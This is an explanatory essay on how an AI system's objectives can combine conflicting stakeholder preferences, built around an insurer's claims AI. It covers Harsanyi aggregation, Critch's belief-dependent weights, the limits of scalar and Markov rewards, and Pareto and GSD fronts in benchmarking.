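Money is an obvious candidate for a common scale, because every payout and dividend has a dollar value. Economists often measure what an outcome is worth to someone by her willingness to pay, which is the most she would pay to get it. Adding up willingness to pay ranks outcomes the same way whether the unit is one dollar or a million dollars.

Suppose a sick claimant needs a $20,000 operation that her insurance contract covers. She has only $3,000 and cannot borrow, so she will go without the operation if the AI refuses her claim. The insurer's shareholders would pay up to $20,000 to avoid covering it. If gains are measured by the most each side would pay, refusing is worth $17,000 more than paying, so the AI should refuse a valid claim. That result depends on how much money she has, not on how badly she needs the operation.

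The insurer could instead ask how much it would have to pay her to give up the operation. Her savings no longer limit her answer, so she might ask for $500,000 or refuse any sum. Shareholders would still need only $20,000 to make up for losing $20,000, so by this measure the AI should pay for the operation. The right question depends on whether she is already entitled to the operation. Her contract suggests she is, but we can't judge entitlement from dollar values alone.

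Economists sometimes correct for wealth by giving a dollar more weight when it goes to a poorer person. For example, if a 1% rise in income adds the same amount to anyone's welfare, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. This correction helps the claimant, but it requires comparing different people's gains, which the planner had hoped to avoid by using money. Dollar values are more convincing when the parties are similarly rich and the stakes are small, as when two large companies disagree about a late payment.

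### When stakeholders hold different beliefs

Stakeholders may disagree about facts as well as about what they want. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) cites several proofs that Harsanyi's approach then fails. If society must maximize expected utility using its own beliefs and values, it generally cannot respect every unanimous preference unless all its members share the same beliefs.

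In the cake example from Desai and colleagues, Alice bets that the cake is red and Bob bets that it is green, and whoever is right gets the whole cake. Each expects 27 from the bet, but only 20 if the robot always splits the cake. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves that a robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this bet. Let r be the weight on Alice's utility and 1−r the weight on Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1−r).

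| Weight on Alice (r) | What the robot does, whatever the colour | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob everything | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice everything | 30 | 0 |

At a weight of exactly 1/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, so the robot could choose between them based on the colour. But Alice would expect at most 20, and at 2/3 the same is true of Bob. So under any fixed weight, at least one of them expects less than 27.

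Critch shows that a policy is Pareto-optimal only if, at each step, it maximizes

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂]

for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. Here o is everything the system has observed so far, P₁(o) is the probability that the first owner's beliefs gave to those observations, and E₁[U₁] is her expected utility by her own beliefs. The other terms are the same for the second owner. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake multiplies Alice's by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Her share of the total weight rises to 90%, well above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. A green cake has the opposite effect. Any starting weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same bet. If the owners share the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

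The insurer's stakeholders could make a similar bet. Suppose policyholders are 80% sure that fraud will be low next year, and shareholders are 80% sure that it will be high. For simplicity, assume that fraud doesn't change the figures for A or C. The two groups could agree that the AI will run A if fraud is low and C if it is high. Policyholders then expect the AI to pay 78% of valid claims, and shareholders expect a profit of $58m. Both groups prefer this to B, and to a coin toss between A and C.

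Desai and colleagues tested such a system in a simulated grid. One owner wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed a fifth of its moves would slip. In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. Each success had multiplied the second owner's relative weight by 0.8, leaving it at about 17% of its starting value. In a world with slipping, the agent's first move slipped, which reduced the first owner's weight to zero.

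The losing owner may then want to end the arrangement. Desai and colleagues estimated the losers' expectations as the agent moved, and found that they fell sharply once the agent turned away from the losers' goal or the losers' weight reached zero. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, suggest that negotiators could write more attractive contracts by making such bets explicit, provided the losers will still honour them. An insurer could find such a bet hard to defend to a claimant whose valid claim it disputes because her representatives misjudged the level of fraud.

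Critch's result also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The insurer's managers have years of claims data that policyholders have never seen, so policyholders should treat the managers' confidence as evidence before betting against it. Critch suggests that parties might trade information for influence over the system, but leaves the method to future work.

A regulator might object to the bet even if both sides want it, because they want it only as long as they disagree about fraud. Greaves mentions Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's view that people's tastes deserve a kind of deference that their factual beliefs don't. A regulator that takes this view could use its own estimate of fraud. If it thought high and low fraud equally likely, it would expect the bet to pay 60% of claims and earn $40m, the same as a coin toss.

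### When stakeholders are undecided themselves

Harsanyi assumed that every stakeholder has complete preferences. Danan and colleagues drop this assumption for individuals and for society, and describe each by a set of utility functions. They consider a society that respects unanimity, in the sense that if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society. Under a technical condition, they prove that society does this if and only if each of its own utility functions has the form

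u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ

give or take a constant, where each uᵢ comes from person i's set and none of the weights θᵢ is negative. If society respects only unanimous indifference, the formula can also include negative weights, so society might rank two options the opposite way from all its members.

So when preferences are incomplete, a planner has to choose both a utility function and a weight for each person. Suppose shareholders care only about profit, while policyholders also want a solvent insurer and accept any weight on claims from 0.6 to 1. Even if everyone agrees to give policyholders' utility a weight of 60% and shareholders' 40%, the overall weight on claims could be anything from 0.36 to 0.6, depending on which of the policyholders' utility functions the planner uses. C comes first at 0.36 and A at 0.6.

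Danan and colleagues point out that society's preferences can be more or less complete than its members'. For example, if two directors both accept every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, neither can rank A against C. The theorem still allows the board to adopt 0.6 alone and rank A first.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a further condition to prevent this. If nobody considers x at least as good as y, society must not consider it so either. Suppose there is some pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way under all their utility functions. Kurata and Nakamura prove that the condition then holds exactly when, for every way of choosing one utility function from each person, society has a utility function that is a weighted sum of those chosen. The theorem by Danan and colleagues requires each of society's utility functions to come from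 some such choice, but it doesn't require society to represent every choice.

If both directors contribute a weight of 0.4, the result can only be 0.4, so the board must keep that weight. The same is true of every other weight up to 0.6. If the board also respects ordinary unanimity, its range must be exactly 0.4 to 0.6, which leaves A and C unranked. If instead one director is undecided and the other accepts only weights from 0.55 to 0.7, and so prefers A to C, the condition allows the board to rank A above C or leave them unranked, but not to rank C at least as high as A.

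The condition limits only how a planner ranks the options, so she can still choose one. The board could run A as a maximal option, provided it did not claim that A was better than C. This is a reply to the objection that groups often appoint a planner because they cannot decide for themselves, and that she may know more than they do.

If policyholders care only about claims and shareholders care only about profit, neither theorem determines how to weigh one group's gains against the other's. Each group's preferences are complete in this case, and a board could satisfy both conditions with any single weight from 0 to 1.

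## What a single reward loses in training

A board that cannot justify any exact weight could still pick a plausible one and train its AI on the resulting score. This scalar reward would stand in for goals that nobody has fully ranked. How well it works depends on which policies the training can produce and on what happens if the board later changes its mind.

### A policy that no weighting selects

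Suppose the board chooses B as a compromise between A and C. No weight w gives B the highest score. On a graph of claims paid against profit, the percentage of claims and the profit in millions of dollars add up to 100 everywhere on the straight line from A to C. B's figures add up to 95, so B lies just inside the line. Choosing a weight is like laying a ruler across the graph at some angle and sliding it outward to the last policy it touches. At every angle, that policy is A or C, or the ruler reaches both at once. B would have to earn more than $45m to come first at any weight.

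Researchers call such a point unsupported. *Scalar reward is not enough* says these points lie in concave regions of the Pareto front, the set of options that no available option dominates. Trying more weights doesn't help, because as the engineers raise w past 0.5, the best policy jumps from C to A and the share of claims paid in full from 30% to 90%.

The standard reply is to choose between A and C with an even coin toss, which on average pays 60% of claims, more than B, and earns the same $40m. But with one toss a year, someone whose house burns down in a C year has only a 30% chance of being paid in full. A separate toss for each claim keeps the yearly totals close to 60% and $40m, but two neighbours with the same contract and the same flood damage may be treated differently, and the insurer can give the one who loses no reason except the toss.

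A defender of the lottery can answer that B also underpays 45% of valid claims, and that claimants have better chances with the toss. That is a good answer if B picks those 45% arbitrarily. But if B follows a rule, such as disputing only large claims, policyholders can at least learn the rule, object to it or buy other cover.

The lottery also causes a problem in training, because a weighted sum never singles out the even toss. The toss ties for best only at w = 0.5, where A and C score just as high. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the same is true of every Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current situation and action. For example, if playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability earns the highest possible reward, so does always playing rock. Engineers who want the toss have to impose it separately.

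A different single reward can select B. Suppose the AI receives one reward at the end of each year, equal to the lower of its two figures (the percentage of claims paid and the profit in millions). B then earns 40, C earns 30 and A earns 10, while a yearly coin toss between A and C averages 20. A coin toss for each claim would tie with B. B's exclusion therefore comes from the weighted sum, which a board can avoid if it is willing to score whole years. But the AI then handles thousands of claims before it gets any feedback, which makes it hard to learn which decisions mattered. The choice also depends on the unit of profit, as it does under any max-min rule.

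### The reply to "Reward is enough"

*Scalar reward is not enough* treats handling several rewards as the general problem and maximizing one scalar as a special case, the opposite of how Silver and colleagues had described them. A scalar is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method built for several rewards can also handle one, but not the reverse. The mathematics is right, though a more general method may be slower on a problem with one clear goal, such as winning at Go.

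The paper's more practical argument is that separate rewards help an AI adapt when the board changes its mind. An AI that receives claims and profit as separate rewards can follow the board's current weight while also learning what would be best under others. If the board moves its weight from 0.6 to 0.4, the AI can switch from A to C almost at once. An AI that has received only the weighted score at 0.6 has to learn again, because the scores of 58 for A and 46 for C don't show how much of each came from claims.

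An argument from biology is less convincing. Evolution selects for reproductive success alone, but it has produced animals with separate drives that work on different timescales. An animal has to respond to pain immediately, for example, but can go hours or days without eating. Separate signals are clearly useful, but a single reward that depends on the animal's current state could still combine them. The paper accepts that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation and acquiring knowledge.

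### Goals that do not add up claim by claim

Skalse and Abate establish exactly which combinations of objectives a Markov reward can express. They define a task as a ranking of all possible policies, and a reward expresses the task if it puts the policies in the same order. They start with several rewards, R₁ to Rₖ, and a rule that ranks policies by the total each is expected to earn on every one. If any Markov reward reproduces that ranking, they prove, then a weighted sum does:

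R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem but is harder to prove, because the proof can use only lotteries over events that some policy could bring about. The result rules out several natural goals, except in degenerate cases.

| Rule for ranking policies | When a single Markov reward can express it |
|---|---|
| Put one objective strictly first and use the next to break ties | All objectives that distinguish between policies rank them identically or in exactly opposite orders |
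| Max-min | One objective is the lowest, or tied for lowest, under every policy |
| Count how many thresholds a policy meets | For each threshold, either every policy meets it or none does |
| Maximize one objective subject to a minimum on another | Every policy meets the minimum, none exceeds it, or both objectives rank policies identically |

To see why, suppose an AI handles equal numbers of motor and home claims, and its decisions don't affect which claims arrive next. Paying a claim is worth 1 to policyholders and 0 to shareholders, while disputing it is worth 0 to policyholders and 1 to shareholders. Let m be the extra reward the AI receives for paying a motor claim instead of disputing it, and h the extra reward for paying a home claim.

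| Claims the AI pays | Policyholders' average | Shareholders' average | Lower of the two | Average reward, compared with paying neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 1 | 0 | 0 | (m + h)/2 |
| Motor only | ½ | ½ | ½ | m/2 |
| Home only | ½ | ½ | ½ | h/2 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Max-min ranks both "motor only" and "home only" above "neither", so m and h must both be positive. But it also ranks "motor only" above "both kinds", which requires h to be negative. No reward can satisfy all three conditions, because paying a home claim adds the same amount to the total whether or not the AI pays motor claims. Under max-min, paying home claims is an improvement only if the AI doesn't already pay motor claims. A board that wants at least half of all claims paid, and then as much profit as possible, ranks these options the same way in all three comparisons, so no single reward can represent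 its preferences either.

The failure is much milder for a board that puts claims strictly first. With w = 0.99, the weighted score ranks the insurer's four policies A, B, D, C, as the board does. It misranks two policies only when they pay almost the same share of claims. For example, a policy that paid 89.9% and earned $30m would score 89.3, just above A's 89.2. Raising w makes such errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them, though few boards would care about those that remain.

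Requiring a reward to express a whole ranking is demanding, since the insurer will run only one policy. Skalse and Abate point out that a Markov reward can make any single policy the only optimal one, provided the policy never randomizes and chooses by the current situation alone. Engineers can give a reward of 0 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other, but they must already know the policy in detail. Training in complex environments also rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. A reward that only penalized departures from B would penalize an AI that paid one claim too generously the same as an AI that wrongly disputed one.

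A single reward can also fail to capture attitudes to risk. A board might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe such caution with a utility function that rises more slowly as the total reward grows. Skalse and Abate prove that, at the discount rates engineers normally use, no Markov reward can reproduce such a function across all possible histories.

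Some instructions are about what must remain possible, such as always being able to return to the starting point. An insurer might similarly require that its AI never leave a claimant unable to appeal. Engineers can write a reward that enforces such an instruction in any one known environment, but the same reward will generally fail in others.

Engineers can still train an AI on such goals. Specialized algorithms exist for several of them, and Skalse and Abate outline a general method, which they have not tested, that adjusts a policy to improve any smooth function of the separate totals, including a softened version of max-min. They do not establish how much a designer loses in the worst case by approximating such a goal with a scalar reward. For the insurer, the loss is 10 points by max-min, with profit in units of $1m, because B scores 40 and C, the best policy that any weighting selects,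 scores 30.

### What pooled judgements leave out

The engineers of a claims AI can write down its reward, but developers of language models usually have to estimate one from people's choices. As Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, describe it, most use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone picks x over y is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Here r(x) and r(y) are the rewards to be estimated. The larger the majority for x, the further apart they are.

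Suppose 60% of the people making the comparisons think like policyholders and 40% like shareholders, and they compare A, A+ and C in pairs, each pair equally often. Policyholders choose A and A+ over C, while shareholders choose C, so A and A+ each beat C 60% of the time. Shareholders choose A+ over A, while policyholders see no difference and pick at random, so A+ beats A 70% of the time. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.69 for A+, 0.14 for A and 0 for C. The reward gap between A+ and A, which differ by $2m, is therefore about four times the gap between A and C, which differ by $60m and 60 percentage points of claims.

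The estimated rewards measure how lopsided the votes were, but are a poor measure of how much was at stake. An AI that maximized them would give up A for a gamble with a 30% chance of A+ and a 70% chance of C, because the gamble has an expected reward of 0.21 and A has a reward of 0.14. For policyholders, who are the majority, the expected share of claims paid would fall from 90% to 48%.

Pooling also hides whether people disagree with one another or are each undecided. A would still be chosen over C 60% of the time if everyone were undecided and picked A three times in five. Developers could tell the cases apart by recording who made each choice. Bao and colleagues say that alignment datasets instead leave out examples on which people disagree, which teaches models to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist.

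Bao and colleagues argue that standard evaluations hide the resulting failures because they give each answer one score and average over users. They wrote 91 prompts in which objectives conflict, legitimate stakeholders disagree or necessary information is missing, and collected 364 responses from four models. Only 13.7% of responses recognized the difficulty and handled it suitably. Counting partial successes raised this to 27.2%. Some failures looked acceptable by ordinary standards, such as cautious answers given without asking whether the user was authorized to do what he wanted, and mainstream answers that merged the stakeholders' positions into one.

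The prompts were synthetic, and the paper presents the test as a demonstration, without claiming that the rates hold in ordinary use. The test did not compare models trained on a single reward with models trained in other ways, so it cannot show that scalar rewards caused the failures. Bao and colleagues also blame the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness for security flaws in about 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, generated in earlier studies. But a model that learned by imitating flawed code could make the same mistakes under any reward.

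*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) provides more direct evidence that training changes whose interests a model puts first. Park compared two versions of Meta's small language model Llama 3.1 8B, from before and after it was trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Each version ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. Every stakeholder made a reasonable request, and the prompt didn't indicate whom to favour. Park collected 400 rankings from each version, 50 per decision.

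| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Shareholders' average rank | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Customers' average rank | 2.88 | 1.88 |
| Distance from equal weights | 0.316 | 0.300 |

The last row adds up how far each stakeholder's share of the ranking points differed from one fifth. This total barely changed, so training moved priority from shareholders to customers without making the rankings much more even. An insurer that asked such a model to draft its claims guidelines would start from priorities that neither its board nor its policyholders had chosen. But the comparison covers all the later training at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of a scalar reward. It also measures only the model's default behavior, and an insurer could tell the model whom to put first.

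In his other study, Park tested whether such instructions work. He wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a commercially attractive one. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can keep producing or halt. Park then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, and counted how often a model that had favoured the cautious option chose the other in most of its 50 answers under pressure. Llama switched in 20 of 30 cases before the later training and in 5 of 57 after it. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini switched in 15 of 60 cases, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60.

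Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, because a model's vendor has fixed the range of recommendations it can give. His evidence doesn't establish this, since he deliberately kept the prompts simple. Many people would also want a model to halt production however hard shareholders pressed. The gap between the two commercial models is more useful to an insurer, because it shows that the choice of vendor can affect which trade-offs are available.

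### Applying preferences after training

A board that expects its priorities to change could keep them out of training and apply them afterwards. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, works out when this is better. His main results concern systems that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an insurance claim is fraudulent. If disputing a valid claim costs c₁ and paying a fraudulent one costs c₂, the insurer should dispute a claim when the probability of fraud is at least c₁/(c₁ + c₂). This threshold is 50% when the costs are equal and 80% when disputing a valid claim costs four times as much as paying a fraudulent one.

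Suppose half of all suspicious claims are 60% likely to be fraudulent and the other half 90% likely. If paying a fraudulent claim and disputing a valid one each cost 1, the insurer should dispute them all, so an AI trained only to get those decisions right has no need to distinguish the two groups and may report 75% for every claim. The board then decides that disputing a valid claim costs 4. An AI that had learned the separate probabilities would dispute only the second group, at an average cost of 0.5 per claim. If the AI reports 75% for every claim, any threshold treats all claims alike, and the insurer can do no better than pay them all, at an average cost of 0.75.

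Gans proves that this can happen quite generally. If building preferences into training reduces the benefit of learning finer distinctions, the system's probabilities bunch closer to the average. Anyone who uses the probabilities correctly then does at least as well with a system trained without preferences, however bad she considers each of the two mistakes. The proof also assumes that the possible results of training can be ranked from least to most informative. The first condition can fail under a common method that multiplies the penalty for each kind of error by a weight. Compared with unweighted training, this method reduces the benefit of learning finer distinctions only if neither weight exceeds 1. If either does, built-in preferences may make the system more informative.

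People may also use the probabilities badly. Gans cites a study of radiologists who overrode confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgements, even though they knew the predictions were well calibrated. If interpreting probabilities takes enough effort, a less informative system with the preferences built in can serve people better. An insurer could avoid this choice by training the AI to estimate probabilities and showing its claims staff only the resulting recommendation.

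For language models, Gans analyses training that rewards good outputs and penalizes moving too far from the original model. The trained model produces output z with probability proportional to

π₀(z) e^(r(z)/λ)

where π₀(z) is the original probability, r(z) is the reward, and a smaller λ means stronger training. Suppose a model advises the insurer's board and at first recommends A, B and C equally often. The developer then trains it on their scores at w = 0.6, divided by 100.

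| | Recommends A | Recommends B | Recommends C | Average score if w stays at 0.6 | Average score if w becomes 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak training (λ = 0.2) | 46% | 29% | 25% | 52.4 | 46.2 |
| Strong training (λ = 0.02) | 99% | 1% | under 1% | 57.9 | 42.1 |
| No training, but the board picks the best recommendation by its current weight | 33% | 33% | 33% | 58 | 54 |

Strong training brings the average close to the maximum if the weight stays the same, but loses about 12 points if it changes. Gans proves that sufficiently strong training does worse than choosing among the original model's outputs afterwards whenever the new weight favours a different output. His comparison assumes that a system can inspect every possible output and pick the best, which takes a lot of computation for a language model, and he accepts that training may be better when time or computing power is short.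 Choosing afterwards doesn't help B either, because the board would still be using a weighted sum.

### Where a single number does no harm

Gans also proves that training on a single reward never makes the average result worse if the goal is fixed and the reward measures it accurately. Winning at Go is such a goal. An inaccurate reward is riskier, because stronger training also favours outputs that score well for the wrong reasons.

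A single reward can also be harmless when the board's preferences are incomplete. The board with weights from 0.6 to 0.8 can train on 0.7 without settling its remaining differences, because A is best at every weight in that range. A board that wants at least 75% of valid claims paid could train on profit alone if every policy the AI could learn already meets that minimum.

The board with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 is in a harder position because the jump from C to A falls inside its range. A difference in weight too small for any director to defend determines which of the two the insurer runs, though both are maximal by the board's own standards. Using a scalar here does no harm beyond excluding B, as long as the directors know the weight was arbitrary and the insurer records claims and profit separately so that they can revisit the choice.

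## Whether undominated sets are small enough to guide a choice

Telling a board to choose an undominated policy helps only if many of its policies are dominated. If the insurer's board counts only claims and profit, dominance rules out one of its four policies, D. Suppose the board decides that future customers matter too, and D is the only policy that would lower the yearly premium, from $1,000 to $900. B still pays more claims and earns more than D, but D now has the advantage of a lower premium, so B no longer dominates it and all four policies remain.

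Adding a measure rarely shrinks the undominated set. If policy x beats policy y on one measure, y cannot dominate x, however many measures the board adds later. A new measure can add a previously dominated policy to the set, but it can remove a policy only if another policy had exactly the same score on every earlier measure.

### How quickly the set grows

Imagine 1,000 options with random scores, no ties, and no connection between an option's score on one measure and its score on another. Sort them from best to worst on the first measure. Only the nine options above it can dominate the tenth. With two measures, the tenth is therefore undominated only if it beats all nine on the second measure, and the chance of that is 1/10. Adding up these chances for every place on the list gives the average number of undominated options:

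1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5

With three measures, the tenth option has to be undominated among the top ten on the other two. On average 2.9 of any ten options are, so its chance is 29%. Repeating the calculation for every place, and then for more measures, gives these averages:

| Independent measures | Undominated options out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
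| 10 | 765 |

The size of the undominated set depends much more on the number of measures than on the number of options. With two measures, only about 14 of a million random options would be undominated.

Real measures are rarely independent. The undominated set is smaller when measures tend to rise together, as scores on two similar exams do, because a few options lead on both, and it is larger when they conflict. Suppose every policy's percentage of claims paid and its profit in millions added up to 100. Any gain on one measure would be a loss on the other, so all 1,000 policies would be undominated. The insurer is closer to this case, since it has three undominated options on claims and profit, while four random options would leave about two. Engineers also seldom compare random options, and if their training method already discards poor policies, few of those that reach the board will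 be dominated.

How much the undominated policies differ matters more than how many there are. If a hundred of them all paid between 88% and 90% of claims and earned similar profits, the board would have little to argue about. It has more to argue about with just A, B and C, which pay anywhere from 30% to 90% of claims.

A rough judgement can sometimes shrink the set again. D pays five percentage points less than B and earns $10m less. The board with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 values a percentage point at $0.67m or more, so for this board these two shortfalls together are worth at least $13.3m a year. If the directors agree that D's lower premium is worth less than that, they can reject D without putting an exact value on the lower premium.

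### Whether one AI system can be called the best

People who compare AI systems have many more measures to consider. They usually test systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and often average the scores. An average is a weighted sum with equal weights, so it depends on the scale of each score, just as the insurer's totals depended on the unit of profit.

*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two decoding strategies, which are procedures for picking each next word from a language model's predictions.

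| | Coherence | Diversity | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Strategy 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.5 |

They imagine weights of 50% on coherence, 30% on diversity and 20% on the human rating, and ask who should decide them. With these weights, strategy 1 wins by 1.38 to 1.32. But if the ratings are out of 5 and an engineer first divides them by 5, so that no score can exceed 1, strategy 2 wins by 0.76 to 0.74 with the same weights and texts. Neither strategy dominates the other, so the winner depends on a choice of scale that a reader of the final ranking would probably never see.

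Engineers can avoid the problem of scale by ranking the systems on each task and combining the rankings. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) calls such benchmarks "ordinal" and those that combine scores "cardinal". It treats tasks as voters and models as candidates, and applies Arrow's theorem to ordinal benchmarks. But adding an irrelevant model can change how an ordinal benchmark ranks the others, just as D's presence changed the winner of the insurer's Borda count.

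Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024) is a software package that measures a benchmark's diversity and sensitivity. Diversity is how much the model rankings differ between the benchmark's tasks, and sensitivity is how much irrelevant changes, such as adding weak models, affect the final result. Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, Social Foundations of Computation found that the more diverse a benchmark was, the more sensitive it was to such changes.

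Picking a winner from a broad benchmark is hard, because the overall ranking can depend on which other models are included. The ranking would be stable if every task ranked the models identically, but then one task would be enough. People add tasks because they expect them to reveal different strengths, and those differences make the ranking unstable. The undominated set is more robust, because adding a model that is worse than an existing one on every task cannot change which of the others are undominated. But if the tasks are numerous and unrelated, most models will be in the set.

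### Fewer survivors without weights

Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, propose a way to shrink the set without choosing weights. They compare classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as honest and fraudulent claims. GSD stands for generalized stochastic dominance, and the method has five steps:

1. Choose the measures and decide which have meaningful differences. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% is twice a rise from 80% to 85%, but "slow", "medium" and "fast" only have an order.
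2. Score each classifier on a sample of data sets.
3. Consider every utility function that fits this information. Each function has to value a result at least as highly as any that is no better on every measure, and to count equal gains in accuracy equally when speed is the same.
4. For each function, average a classifier's utility over the data sets. One classifier dominates another if its average is at least as high under every function and higher under at least one.
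5. Keep the classifiers that no other classifier dominates. These form the GSD-front.

The third and fourth steps use a multi-utility representation, like the board's range of weights, but the utility functions come from the measures themselves, so nobody has to justify a range of weights.

For comparison, Jansen and colleagues also compute a Pareto front, from which they drop a classifier only if a single rival dominates it on every data set. The difference shows in an example adapted from theirs, with two classifiers here called K and L:

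| Data set | K | L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75%, slow | 99%, slow |
| 2 | 85%, fast | 91%, fast |
| 3 | 91%, fast | 85%, fast |
| 4 | 96%, slow | 75%, slow |

Each classifier is more accurate on two of the four data sets, so both are on the Pareto front. But both have the same three results, though in a different order, with fast results of 91% and 85% and a slow result of 75%. The remaining result is also slow, at 99% for L and 96% for K. If the next job is equally likely to resemble any of the four data sets, L has the higher expected utility under every function, and only L is on the GSD-front.

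This comparison ignores which data set produced which result. That is reasonable when the data sets are a random sample of future jobs. It would be much harder to defend if each row were a different group of policyholders, because switching from K to L would lower the fourth group's accuracy by 21 percentage points to benefit others.

Jansen and colleagues applied the method to seven classifiers and 80 data sets from OpenML, a platform for sharing data and results. They measured accuracy, training time and the time taken to classify new cases. All seven classifiers were on the Pareto front, but only three were on the GSD-front: a random forest (which combines many decision trees), a single decision tree, and k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a case based on the most similar known cases. The single decision tree dominated the other four.

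Jansen and colleagues admit that this result may look unexpected, but say that a closer look at OpenML's performance figures confirms it. OpenML users upload results for models with varying settings, so the sample may not be representative. A different choice of data sets could also change the front, so they tested whether a support vector machine, which was not on the front in their sample, might belong on it for the wider population of data sets. At the 5% significance level, they could rule out dominance by four of its six rivals, but not by the decision tree or logistic regression.

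Even after this narrowing, none of the seven could be called the best without a judgement about how much speed is worth. Jansen and colleagues recommend the method mainly for checking whether a newly proposed classifier could improve on existing ones.

Garces Arias and colleagues used the same method on text from a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They took 50 passages from Wikipedia and news articles and compared the human continuation of each with five that the model wrote, each using a different decoding strategy. Two of the researchers rated every text without knowing its source, and an automatic score called Q\*Text served as the third measure. The tests rejected the hypothesis that any of the five strategies dominated human writing, which supported placing it on the front. This conclusion might not hold if more than one of the 50 passages were unrepresentative. The front also depends on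 the weights within Q\*Text, which combines coherence, diversity and perplexity (how surprising a text is to a language model), although it needs no weights between the three measures.

### Putting rules in order

Engineers can also narrow the set by deciding that some measures matter more than others. In 2019 Censi and colleagues proposed "rulebooks" for self-driving cars. A rulebook ranks rules by priority but may leave some pairs unranked. One action is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important rule.

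*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two robots that meet in a narrow corridor. Avoiding a collision comes first. Keeping a safe distance and staying inside the permitted area both rank below it, and neither has priority over the other. Any path that avoids a collision beats one that causes it, but a path that passes too close and a path that leaves the permitted area are incomparable.

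The insurer's board could rank claims and profit above premiums, without ranking claims against profit. B would then beat D again, because D is better only on premiums. The board would not have to assign dollar values, but this ranking is drastic, because a policy that paid slightly more claims and earned slightly more profit would win even if it doubled everyone's premium.

Adding such a priority refines the partial order, meaning that it keeps every existing strict preference and may add more. Lercher and colleagues describe two other ways to refine one. Engineers can merge two unranked measures into one, using any formula that rises with both, or add new measures below all the existing ones to break ties. Dominated options stay dominated after a refinement, so refining can shrink the undominated set but never enlarge it. This is why premiums bring D back when they count as a third measure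 on a par with the others, but not when they only break ties.

Changing a weight can select a policy that was not the best under the old weight. If the board moves w from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, the best policy changes from C to A. Choosing the first weight refines the dominance ranking, but replacing it with another does not refine the ranking under the first weight.

Lercher and colleagues apply this to ships using posetal games, in which each player's goals are partially ordered. When two ships might collide, international rules specify which should give way and which should hold its course. With three ships, one may have to give way to a second and hold its course for a third, and may be unable to do both. The rules put avoiding a collision first but do not rank the other two duties.

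In one simulation, three ships approached one another in a triangle. Each had 41 possible paths, which makes 68,921 combinations. Lercher and colleagues counted the equilibria, which are the combinations where no ship could do better by its own standards if it alone changed path.

| What the ships' preferences contain | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| The law alone | 102 |
| Also each ship's own goals, ranked below the law | 17 |
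| Also, one ship ranks giving way above holding its course | 11 |
| Also, another ship ranks holding its course above giving way | 6 |

The legal rules alone, though incomplete, excluded more than 99.8% of the combinations. In a version where one ship was fishing, the researchers added priorities between classes of vessel, which reduced the legal equilibria from 92 to 50. In all 42 that disappeared, a ship under power failed to give way to the fishing vessel. Lercher and colleagues prove that refining the players' preferences can never add an equilibrium. It could in principle remove all of them, whereas a single decision-maker choosing from a finite list always has at least one undominated option.

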